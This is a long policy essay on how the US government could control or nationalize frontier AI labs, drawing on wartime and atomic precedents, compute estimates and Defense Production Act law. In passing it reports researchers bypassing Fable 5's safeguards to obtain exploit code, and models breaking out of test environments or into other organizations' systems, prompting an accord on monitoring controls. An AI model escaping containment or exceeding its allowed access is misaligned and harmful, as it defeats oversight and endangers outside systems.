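# Nationalizing AI Labs: Historical Precedents and the Case for a Government AGI Project

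## Forms of government control over AI labs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. A handful of private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lead the attempt to build it. Companies that develop the most capable AI models of their time are called frontier labs. Governments have taken over or directed strategic industries before, mostly in wartime, and a growing number of American politicians, executives and analysts now ask whether the same will happen to frontier labs. Could a government take over these labs, and what would count as a takeover?

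In the ordinary sense, nationalization means that the state takes ownership of a company, or takes over running it. That definition misses much of what a government might want from an AI lab, which has less to do with its shares than with who can copy its model and who can use it. It helps to split control into four powers:

- **Ownership:** who holds the shares and collects the profits.
- **Direction:** who decides what the lab works on, and how fast.
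- **Knowledge:** who may see the research and the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights has the model.
- **Use and release:** who may run the model, sell it, publish it or withdraw it.

Full nationalization would give the state all four. But a government can hold one without the others, as in most real cases.

### Intel, Fable 5 and China's private labs

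The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is the clearest case of ownership with little formal control. In August 2025, Intel agreed to give the government just under 10 percent of its shares for $8.9 billion, money that the government had already awarded it in grants but not yet paid. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It became one of Intel's largest shareholders but gained almost no formal say over which chips the company makes or who sees the designs. The government can also put informal pressure on a company without owning shares in it. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that the administration held stakes in roughly 20 private companies, including Intel, by June 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but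 Trump agrees with Bernie*).

The government owned no part of Anthropic when it forced the company's best model off the market. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the model in two versions. Fable 5, with heavy safeguards, was for the general public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, was for a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the company received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

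A report by Amazon researchers had alarmed officials. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models on the market found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. These were Anthropic's tests of its own product, and the government never published its side. On June 26 officials let Mythos 5 return to a first group of over 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). They lifted the controls on June 30, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic first had to agree to a set of security commitments, as The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on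 Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

Control of release also gave the government some of the other powers. The clause on foreign employees determined who inside the company could work with the model, which is control of knowledge. Officials also had some influence on what Anthropic's engineers built, because during the talks the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Ownership did not change. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, but complained that this order followed no such process.

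China controls its private labs through a third pattern, which The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls state steering. Beijing requires companies to register their models, reviews their cybersecurity, sets rules for their data, buys their services, influences who gets computing power and pairs them with state-owned enterprises. It also passes guidance through party channels. The state therefore has little need to seize a lab, and doing so could backfire. The labs depend on elite engineers, open research networks and paying customers, and a seized lab that lost its best people could fall behind even with priority access to state computers. The essay lists conditions under which Beijing might go further, such as a war over Taiwan or an indispensable lab that resists guidance on military work. Even then, according to the essay, Beijing would probably tighten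 licensing and issue direct instructions before resorting to expropriation.

American analysts often treat Chinese AI labs as already nationalized because of civil-military fusion, Beijing's policy of moving technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that these labs are deeply involved in China's military industry, and notes that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. "No evidence" is probably too strong, since a senior State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, had supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official spoke anonymously, so the claim is hard for outsiders to verify. Either way, the Chinese state directs these companies to a large extent and has a say in how their technology is used, while leaving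 most of their shares in private hands.

### Soft nationalization

In 2024, before the Intel deal and the Fable 5 order, the AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted that the US government would gain control over privately owned AI labs bit by bit, through rules, contracts, access and pressure. They called this "soft nationalization." They were arguing against forecasts of a single Manhattan Project for AI, especially Leopold Aschenbrenner's.

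Their argument starts from premises that most people in the debate accept. Private American labs lead the field, advanced AI will matter for national security, and the US government puts a very high priority on military and technological superiority. So the government will want more control over the labs as the models improve. Their claim that it would stop short of a takeover is disputed, and they give three reasons for it. First, policymakers would fear that merging the labs would remove the competition and incentives that put the United States ahead. Second, the companies are enormous, and labs such as Google's are so entangled with the rest of the business that separating them would bring years of legal and political resistance. Third, the government can probably get the security it wants from cheaper measures.

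Of these reasons, the one about size has grown stronger since then. Cheng and Katzke had in mind parent companies worth over a trillion dollars. Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that by September 2026 OpenAI alone was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Their claim that American policymakers are reluctant to meddle in markets looks weaker now that the administration holds some 20 corporate stakes. The third reason matters most. If rules and pressure can secure model weights and keep dangerous models off the market, a takeover adds little. If they can't, the first two reasons are only drawbacks, which governments accept in a crisis.

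Cheng and Katzke describe thirteen groups of measures, or "policy levers", each running from mild to severe. Sorted by the four powers, a selection looks like this:

| Power | Lighter levers | Heavier levers |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A minority stake; a "golden share" with a veto over major decisions | A majority stake, as in General Motors in 2009; a full buyout, as with the railroad Conrail in 1976 |
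| Direction | Contracts; joint research; government advisers to management | Seats on the board; approval of executives; merging teams into a federal agency |
| Knowledge | Reports on large training runs; resident inspectors | Security clearances for researchers; classified research; state ownership of discoveries |
| Use and release | Identity checks on customers; reports of misuse | A license for each sensitive use; a mandatory off switch; the state as sole distributor |

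They don't rule out a full government takeover. Their example is a hypothetical scenario set in 2035, in which a small biotech startup's AI turns out to be able to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. The government buys the company outright, gives its staff security clearances and bans the technique everywhere else. If talent drains to China and Saudi Arabia, or China takes the lead in drone swarms, they expect the government to use travel restrictions, security clearances, partnerships and board seats instead.

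The term "soft nationalization" is too broad if it covers everything in the left-hand column. Banks and nuclear plants also have inspectors and reporting duties, yet nobody says that the United States has softly nationalized its banks. If every contract and disclosure rule counts, soft nationalization is just regulation, and the prediction that it will happen is almost true by definition. The term is more useful when it describes the combined effect of many controls. A lab that needs clearances for its staff, permission for its releases and the state's goodwill for its electricity has lost much of its independence, whoever owns it.

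### How far Washington has gone

The Cairo Review arranges similar measures into three stages. In the first, visibility, the government learns what the labs are building through reports, model evaluations, disclosure of large computing clusters, and notice of incidents. In the second, conditional permission, the government gets access to training runs, limits who may use a model or publish its weights, and has a say over high-risk cyber and biological capabilities. In the third, operational integration, labs run classified development streams, come to depend on defense contracts, and get priority for chips and power, while the government directs some of their capacity. Outright seizure becomes a serious option only if all these measures fail or a crisis strikes.

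Four triggers could push Washington to the third stage or past it:

- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold in cyber, biological, research or strategic ability, especially if its own developer calls general release unsafe.
- Officials learn of a major training run or a jump in capability too late, or cannot evaluate it themselves.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand guaranteed access and the right to override the vendor.
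- A rival springs a surprise, such as a Chinese breakthrough or proof that another state has paired frontier models with its military.

The essay treats Mythos as an early version of the first. The third is partly visible in the NSA's reported use of Mythos and in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

These stages are more useful for sorting measures by severity than for predicting their sequence, since American policy has not followed them in order. The first stage is still largely voluntary. Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to demand safety-test results, but Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office. Trump's own order of June 2, 2026 asks companies to give the government early access to their most advanced models, and he cut the review period from 90 days to 30 before signing, as Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026)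 reported. Ten days later, the government issued the Fable 5 directive, a stage-two measure, and withdrew it within three weeks.

Improvised control has drawbacks. Anthropic and OpenAI both pressed the administration in June to replace case-by-case decisions with a fixed review process, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Cairo Review points to a strategic drawback as well: each time Washington shows that it can switch off an American model overnight, foreign customers have more reason to choose Chinese models with downloadable weights, which nobody can withdraw once they have a copy.

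The administration's next move was gentler. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for all AI. The accord followed a run of incidents in which models from several of these companies had broken out of test environments or into other organizations' systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor a model during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duty. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data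 centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and suggested a 10-person board to police AI safety, without naming any members.

In December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs, the six companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to announce by that day how they will put technical controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then too, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) pointed out on December 6, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

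On the Cairo Review's scale, the accord barely reaches the first stage. The labs choose and pay the auditors, the auditors report to the labs' own boards, and none of the published terms entitles the government to read the results or stop a release. The June order goes further on government access because it offers officials an early look at the models. The accord matters more as groundwork for regulation. Its text says the measures may one day become law, and auditors would already be at work if a regulator wanted to make audits compulsory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", Basu writes. Fear of harsher measures probably also motivates the labs. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that company sources said in May they were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

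### Public shares in AI companies

A separate debate is about money. On June 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would levy a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, sit on the boards and pay dividends to Americans. Three days later, Trump said that the government might also take stakes in the labs, and called the idea a "partnership". His version came partly from the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pitched Trump a government stake in early 2025, and talks since then have centered on companies handing over shares voluntarily, with the returns going to the public (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

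One argument for both plans is that if AI makes a few companies immensely rich while displacing workers, public shares would give everyone a claim on the gains. Trump added that this would make people like the technology more. Half of OpenAI at $1.4 trillion and half of Anthropic at the $965 billion valuation from its May funding round would have a market value of about $1.2 trillion, or roughly $3,500 for each American. But dividends require profits. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI projections of $44 billion in losses between 2023 and 2029, and he suspects that a stake in such a company would amount to a bailout.

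The plans differ sharply on the other three powers. The passive shares the administration has discussed would resemble the Intel deal. Sanders wants the fund to be able to block corporate decisions that could harm the public, and half the votes plus board seats would let it direct the labs and, in practice, veto releases.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, argues that state ownership would speed up a fusion of companies and government that is already under way. He fears a central government AI that could rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity and conduct mass surveillance of Americans. These dangers depend on control over what models do, which a fund that only collected dividends would not have. His objection therefore applies to the Sanders bill, but to passive stakes only if they later gave the government control. However, the Fable 5 order had already shown that officials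 can intervene in a model's release without owning any shares.

Adam Thierer rejects both versions in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), though he uses "soft" nationalization more narrowly than Cheng and Katzke, to mean equity stakes and profit-sharing. Thierer argues that markets show which ideas work by letting firms try and fail, while a government that co-owns some of the firms has to decide which of them deserve support. Even a passive shareholder has this problem, since a state with a trillion dollars in two labs has a motive to favor them over a newcomer and to go easy on them when a safety rule would lower their share price. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulations. A tax on profits gives the public a share without the conflict of interest, but it collects nothing while a company loses money, whereas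 a stake taken early gains from any rise in value before the first profitable year. Which is better depends on whether that rise has already happened when the government takes its shares.

### Subsidies and public computing

Governments can also pay for capacity while leaving companies under private control. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidize chip factories in the United States. Recipients had to accept conditions, including a ten-year limit on expanding advanced chipmaking in China, but they kept ownership of the factories and decided what to make in them.

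Public computing goes further because the state supplies the machines. The National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024, gives academic researchers access to computing power, data and models that they could not otherwise afford. The Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025, has the Department of Energy combine its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for training scientific models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed on as partners. In both programs the government owns or funds the resource and directs its use, so it has a form of all four powers over that resource, but it gains none of them over a frontier lab.

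A government can convert a subsidy into an ownership stake after awarding it. One administration awarded Intel a CHIPS Act subsidy, and the next converted the unpaid part into government-owned shares in the company.

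## What earlier government programs controlled, and how AI differs

People who expect a government takeover of AI usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, predicts in *IV. The Project* (2024) that officials in Washington will soon ask whether they need an "AGI Manhattan Project". The Manhattan Project was an extreme case, because the government held all four powers over the bomb and has seldom held all four over anything else.

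### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project started slowly. President Roosevelt set up a committee in October 1939, after learning of a letter in which Albert Einstein warned that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs". The government's first spending was $6,000 in February 1940, according to Gosling (2010) in *The Manhattan Project*. Private foundations paid for most of the early research. In July 1941, British scientists reported that about ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry. According to Ord (2022) in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the head of the American committee filed the report away without showing it to his scientists, and a physicist from the British program eventually flew over to ask why nobody had replied. Ord calculates that the United States spent about $15 million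 in the three years before September 1942 and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after.

That September the Army gave command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days he had moved to buy a site in Tennessee and secured a higher priority for scarce materials. He pursued several ways of making bomb fuel at once because nobody knew which would work. He also built full-size factories without building pilot plants first. When copper ran short, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets.

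The government owned the Manhattan Project's factories, but private companies built and ran them. Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Tennessee Eastman operated it. Groves persuaded the chemical company DuPont to take on plutonium production by appealing to its managers' patriotism, although they told him the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low. The Army hired these companies without taking their shares, so even this project is a poor example of a state seizing existing firms.

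By the end of the war, Groves had spent about $2.2 billion, and the project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Ord estimates that bad conditions drove so many workers to quit that around 500,000 people worked on it in total. In a comparison for the Congressional Research Service, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, Stine (2009) converts the cost to $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The original estimate for 1942 to 1944 had been about $148 million. Stine and Ord agree that the project took 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in its most expensive year, but Stine dates that year to 1946 and Ord to 1944. Ord's date fits better with employment, which peaked in June 1944.

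Groves controlled knowledge through compartmentalization. Workers learned only what their own jobs required and could discuss them only with designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum. Many learned what they had been making from radio reports about Hiroshima. The scientists objected, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, insisted on weekly colloquia there. *Documents from Restricted Data*, by Wellerstein, reproduces a memo describing Oppenheimer's compromise between Groves's rules and the free exchange his colleagues wanted. Congress knew less than the scientists did. By Groves's own account, which Stine cites, congressional leaders effectively gave the War Department a blank check in February 1944 without knowing what it was for.

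All this secrecy still failed to hide the project from the Soviet Union. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) cites the project's official history for the number of leak investigations. Moscow had a summary of the British report by September 1941, and in 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Ord cites estimates that spying saved the Soviet program one to two years. Soviet scientists also guessed that a bomb project existed from the secrecy itself, because the names of leading American physicists had vanished from the journals.

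The president and a few advisers controlled the bomb's use. In July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 other project scientists petitioned President Truman not to drop it before Japan had heard the full surrender terms and had a chance to accept them. James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, opposed the petition, and it never reached Truman. Groves fired many of the signatories. Researchers who join a government AGI project hoping to influence how it uses the technology would probably have less influence than they do now at a private lab, where they can at least resign and talk to the press.

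### Wartime factories and research contracts

The government controlled most of the war economy more loosely. The War Production Board, which Roosevelt created in January 1942, decided who got scarce materials, and within weeks it stopped civilian car production. Under its Controlled Materials Plan, it divided steel, copper and aluminum among the armed forces and other agencies, which passed their shares on to contractors. Ford and General Motors kept their shareholders and managers, but they made tanks and aircraft because they could get steel only for those. The government also paid for many new factories and sold most of them after the war. The board closed in late 1945.

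The same method would suit AI, because a government that allocated advanced chips and electricity could decide which labs trained large models. It would work less well for secrecy, because a steel quota limits what a factory produces but doesn't stop an engineer from describing the product to someone else.

Roosevelt set up a separate agency for research, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), in June 1941 under the engineer Vannevar Bush. It ran the uranium work until the Army took over, and it contracted with universities and companies for research on radar, new fuzes and medicines. It spent roughly half a billion dollars in all. Its usual contract let the inventor's employer keep the patent and gave the government a free license. The OSRD owned very little, but it chose the research problems and kept the results secret during the war.

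Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat measured the long-run effects in *America, Jump-Started* (2023) by linking OSRD contracts to patents. They defined a cluster as one field of technology in one US county, and compared clusters by how much of the wartime work they had received. The heavily funded clusters produced more patents than the others after the war, and the gap lasted until at least the 1970s. High-tech employment and the number of new firms also grew there. Bush's staff deliberately picked strong research centers, so some of these places might have grown anyway, but the comparison with their prewar record makes it unlikely that selection explains the whole gap. The study is good evidence that a state can direct urgent research without owning the researchers' employers, and that the industry can flourish afterwards.

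### The atomic monopoly

In 1945 Congress had to decide who would run the atomic bomb program in peacetime. The May-Johnson bill would have kept a strong military role and punished security breaches with up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Scientists from the program lobbied against it, and Truman withdrew his support. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead gave the program to a civilian body, the five-member Atomic Energy Commission, which took over on January 1, 1947.

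The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put atomic energy under civilian control but kept it a government monopoly. The government owned all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and nearly all the facilities that could produce it. The act also created Restricted Data, a legal category covering information about atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for power. This information was secret from the moment of its creation, even if a private researcher produced it, until the Atomic Energy Commission released it. Other information normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Restricted Data would be the closest American precedent for a law that made advanced AI research secret from its creation.

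The monopoly didn't last abroad. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952, even though the act had cut it off from most of the research it had helped to start. At home, the monopoly kept companies out of nuclear power, so in 1954 Congress let them build and own reactors under license. The government owned the fuel for another decade. It kept the weapons and the Restricted Data rules, which remain in force.

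The commission now had to both promote and regulate an industry. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving research to one agency and safety to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government that ran an AGI project and also licensed its private competitors would face the same conflict of interest, with far more money involved than in the equity stakes Thierer objects to.

### Railroads and electricity

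The federal government took over the railroads in December 1917, when freight cars had jammed the eastern ports and coal was running short. Shareholders kept their shares, and the government guaranteed each company a payment based on its average operating income over the previous three years. For 26 months, a federal Railroad Administration pooled locomotives and freight cars, decided which traffic moved first, and set wages and rates. The Treasury lost more than $1 billion. Rail unions wanted permanent public ownership, but Congress returned the lines to their owners in March 1920 and strengthened federal regulation.

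Railroads suited a temporary takeover because the tracks were still there when it ended. An AI lab is harder to hand back in working order because its most valuable people can leave during the takeover, and a model that was the best in the world at the start would be obsolete 26 months later.

In 1948 the British government took over more than 500 private and municipal electricity businesses, gave the private shareholders government-backed stock, and ran the industry until selling most of it in 1990 and 1991. In the United States, most customers got their power from private companies, but state commissions set the prices and required the companies to serve everyone in their territory. Both countries ended up with near-universal supply, so government ownership was not necessary for wide access.

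Utility regulation would be a reasonable model if the main worry about AI were that a few companies might overcharge or refuse customers, but it fits the security worry badly. A utility commission makes a company serve everyone, whereas the Fable 5 order made a company stop serving foreigners. Regulators can also set a fair price for electricity because the product hardly changes from year to year.

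### Apollo and the Human Genome Project

Two other large programs needed no takeover. The Apollo moon program cost about $98 billion in 2008 dollars over 14 years, by Stine's figures, and also peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP. NASA set the goal and paid private contractors to build the spacecraft. The Human Genome Project took 13 years at about $400 million a year, according to *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020). Its public funders had the results published for anyone to use, and no government tried to stop a private company, Celera, from competing with the project.

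| Program | Ownership | Direction | Knowledge | Use and release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | State plants, private contractors | Army | Secret, in compartments | President |
| War Production Board | Mostly private | Board, through materials | Little control | Board limited civilian goods |
| OSRD | Private | OSRD chose the problems | Secret during the war | Mainly the armed forces |
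| Atomic Energy Commission, 1947–1954 | State | State | Restricted Data | State |
| US railroads, 1917–1920 | Private | State | No special control | State set rates and priorities |
| British electricity, 1948–1990 | State | State | No special control | State |
| US electric utilities | Mostly private | Companies, under supervision | Open accounts | Commissions set prices and access |
| Apollo | State spacecraft, private contractors | NASA | Largely open | NASA |
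| Human Genome Project | Public data | Public funders | Open | Anyone |

Only the atomic programs combined state ownership with lasting control of knowledge, and they started before a private atomic industry existed.

### How AI differs from the bomb

In 1942 the US government was the only possible customer for an atomic bomb. Stine considers this one reason the Manhattan Project and Apollo are weak models for other research. Each had one buyer and one clear goal. Federal energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s had several conflicting goals and depended on private buyers, and most observers have judged it less successful. AI resembles the energy case more closely. More than a billion people use it, private investors fund it, and AGI has no test as clear as detonating a bomb. A government that absorbed the frontier labs would have to run a huge consumer business, shut it down, or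 split it off from the research.

Knowledge about AI is also harder to contain than nuclear research was. Nuclear physicists began withholding results in 1940, early enough to keep a useful finding from Germany. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite could control a chain reaction. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and never discovered their mistake, so they depended on heavy water, which was much scarcer and came from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. AI companies and universities, however, published the basic methods behind today's models years ago. A government could try to protect the newest techniques, which labs already keep to themselves, but it can't make the published ones secret again.

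Stealing an AI model also gives the thief more than stealing bomb secrets did. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union only descriptions, so it still had to find uranium and build reactors before it had a bomb. A thief with a model's weights needs only enough computers to run it. Ord warns that even a lab as secure as Los Alamos would probably lose its key ideas within two months to two years of each breakthrough. This estimate relies heavily on Soviet spying, which drew on unusually many ideological sympathizers, as Ord acknowledges. Still, the Manhattan Project had remote sites, military guards and wartime censorship, which commercial labs lack.

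Defenders of the analogy reply that computing power is scarce and physical, as uranium was. A reader commenting on the essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* compares large training clusters to uranium enrichment, the difficult step that outsiders could monitor, and points out that electricity and aerospace had no such choke point. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) likewise argue that projects are visible as long as frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

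The reply is right about training, and chips may even be a better choke point than uranium was. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but lower-grade ore was too common for them to keep others out for long. Advanced chips come from a handful of factories that rivals have found very hard to copy. But every bomb needed scarce uranium, while running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Control over chips therefore gives a government power over who trains the next large model, and much less power over a model whose weights have already spread.

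### What a national project would add

A large budget helps only once researchers have broken a problem into parts that many teams can work on at once. Levin and Maas call this stage the "runway". In their example, no amount of money in 1932 would have produced an atomic bomb by 1935, because the basic science was missing. In 2020, they thought AGI had probably not reached the runway, partly because no AI lab had even a multibillion-dollar annual budget, and they expected companies to invest far more if anyone could make a convincing case that AGI was close.

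Private companies now spend at the scale of the Manhattan Project, which took about 0.4 percent of US GDP at its peak. Levin and Maas put that share at about $80 billion a year and described an AGI effort of that size as effectively beyond private means. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the same share at about $122 billion in 2025. Stargate, the data center venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, promised $500 billion over four years, an average of $125 billion a year. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* rounds that to $100 billion a year, roughly the peak of the Manhattan Project as a share of the economy. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors that they planned to spend a combined total of at least $490 billion on capital projects that year.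 Some of that pays for warehouses and foreign sites, but a government project that matched the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would add about a quarter to the total.

A government could add more by pooling the computers that companies already own. Berg and Ho, who work at the research group Epoch AI, estimated in July 2025 that a national project could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That is some 10,000 times the computation behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and about two years ahead of the existing trend. They reached this scale in two ways:

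- **From a budget:** They assumed $244 billion a year for three years, which is 0.8 percent of GDP, and allowed for chips to improve by 30 percent a year. A 100-day run would then reach about 1.2 × 10^29 operations.
- **From chip sales:** They projected Nvidia's sales and assumed that one project got most of the American supply, equal to about 27 million of the company's H100 chips. That gives about 3 × 10^29.

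The first calculation assumes a budget share twice the Manhattan Project's peak of 0.4 percent. Berg and Ho based it on NASA's entire budget in the Apollo years, so using the Manhattan Project's share instead would halve the result. They thought the electricity demand was manageable. The chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use, but developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could give the project priority.

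Berg and Ho's estimate for pooling alone is the most useful part of their work today. They calculate that if the government put existing computers under one organization, the largest project would have four to five times as much computing power, which would bring progress forward by about a year. Such a project would still need time for smaller test runs, and more money wouldn't shorten them much. It might also begin during a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, just as new supplies stopped. The government would also need companies to agree to hand over computers that they own and their customers are using, or the legal power to force them.

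## What US law lets the government compel or seize

A president would need legal authority to take the labs' computers or the labs themselves. US law gives the government wide power to make companies sell to it, but little power to take them over without Congress. The government can keep private research secret only in some cases. Officials are also largely free to stop buying from a company. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to force Anthropic to sell to it, then blacklisted the company instead.

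### Compelling a sale

The main law on forced sales is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. It lets the government place priority orders, which a supplier must fill before anyone else's. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that a priority order to an AI company would get the government the same product as other customers, only sooner. Agencies regularly use priority orders, including for software, and in 2024 a congressional commission asked for AI to be given the highest priority rating.

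Allocation goes further. The president can make a company accept a contract, and can distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions national defense seems to require. Truman's officials rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War, and the Trump and Biden administrations redirected vaccines and test kits during the pandemic. Since "facilities" could plausibly include data centers, allocation is probably the best existing legal basis for pooling the companies' computers. But presidents have rarely used it since the 1950s, so courts have had little chance to set its limits. The act also exempts employment contracts, so a president couldn't use it to stop engineers from quitting.

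Neither power transfers ownership. The original act also let the president requisition equipment, materials and facilities, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. Congress has kept renewing the core of the act, most recently through September 2026, according to Rozenshtein. The administration evidently still treats the act as in force, because in October it turned to DPA funding to expand oil refining (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, 2026). Grabow complains in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that presidents of both parties have made a wartime law into a general-purpose tool of economic intervention.

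Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on a much milder part of the act, which lets the government collect information from industry. Companies had to report on their training runs, model weights and safety-test results, and Republicans called even that overreach.

The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic was far more coercive. The company's contract terms barred the military from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree on February 24, 2026. If it refused, he said, he would either cut it off as a security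 risk or invoke the DPA to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argued the next day that the legality of such an order would depend on what it demanded. If the government wanted the same model without the contract terms, its lawyers could argue that identical weights make an identical product and that the allocation power lets the president set the conditions of sale. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Under the regulations, a company may normally refuse a priority order if it doesn't supply the item or if the buyer rejects its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can override the refusal.

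Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation language arguably favored the government. Lin's later findings strengthen the government's case. She found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions on military use and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would be much harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the act does not clearly authorize the president to make a company build something it doesn't already make. The Supreme Court has grown skeptical of presidents who claim broad powers under vague statutes, and it recently struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs on such grounds. Anthropic could also argue that training choices are editorial choices, so the order would violate its free speech rights by forcing it to express values it rejects. Courts haven't settled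 whether training choices count as editorial.

The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A federal magistrate judge in New York refused to order this, finding that the bureau wanted a power Congress had chosen not to grant. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act (DPA), because it expressly allows compulsion.

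Hegseth never issued the order. A threat may often be enough, since defying a DPA order is a crime and a company would probably have to comply first and sue afterwards.

### Seizing a company

On April 8, 1952, hours before a national steel strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Truman argued that a stoppage would deprive the troops in Korea of weapons. The mills' executives stayed on to run them for the government, and the owners kept their shares. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled for them, 6–3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that Truman had neither. Two statutes did allow seizures, including the DPA's requisition title, but the government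 admitted that it had not met their conditions. In 1947, Congress had also considered and rejected seizure as a remedy for strikes. Truman returned the mills, and the workers then went on strike for 53 days.

Congress had usually authorized seizures by earlier wartime presidents. Wilson took over the railroads under a 1916 statute. A 1940 law let Roosevelt take over factories that refused military orders, and in 1943 Congress extended that power to plants and mines where strikes threatened war production.

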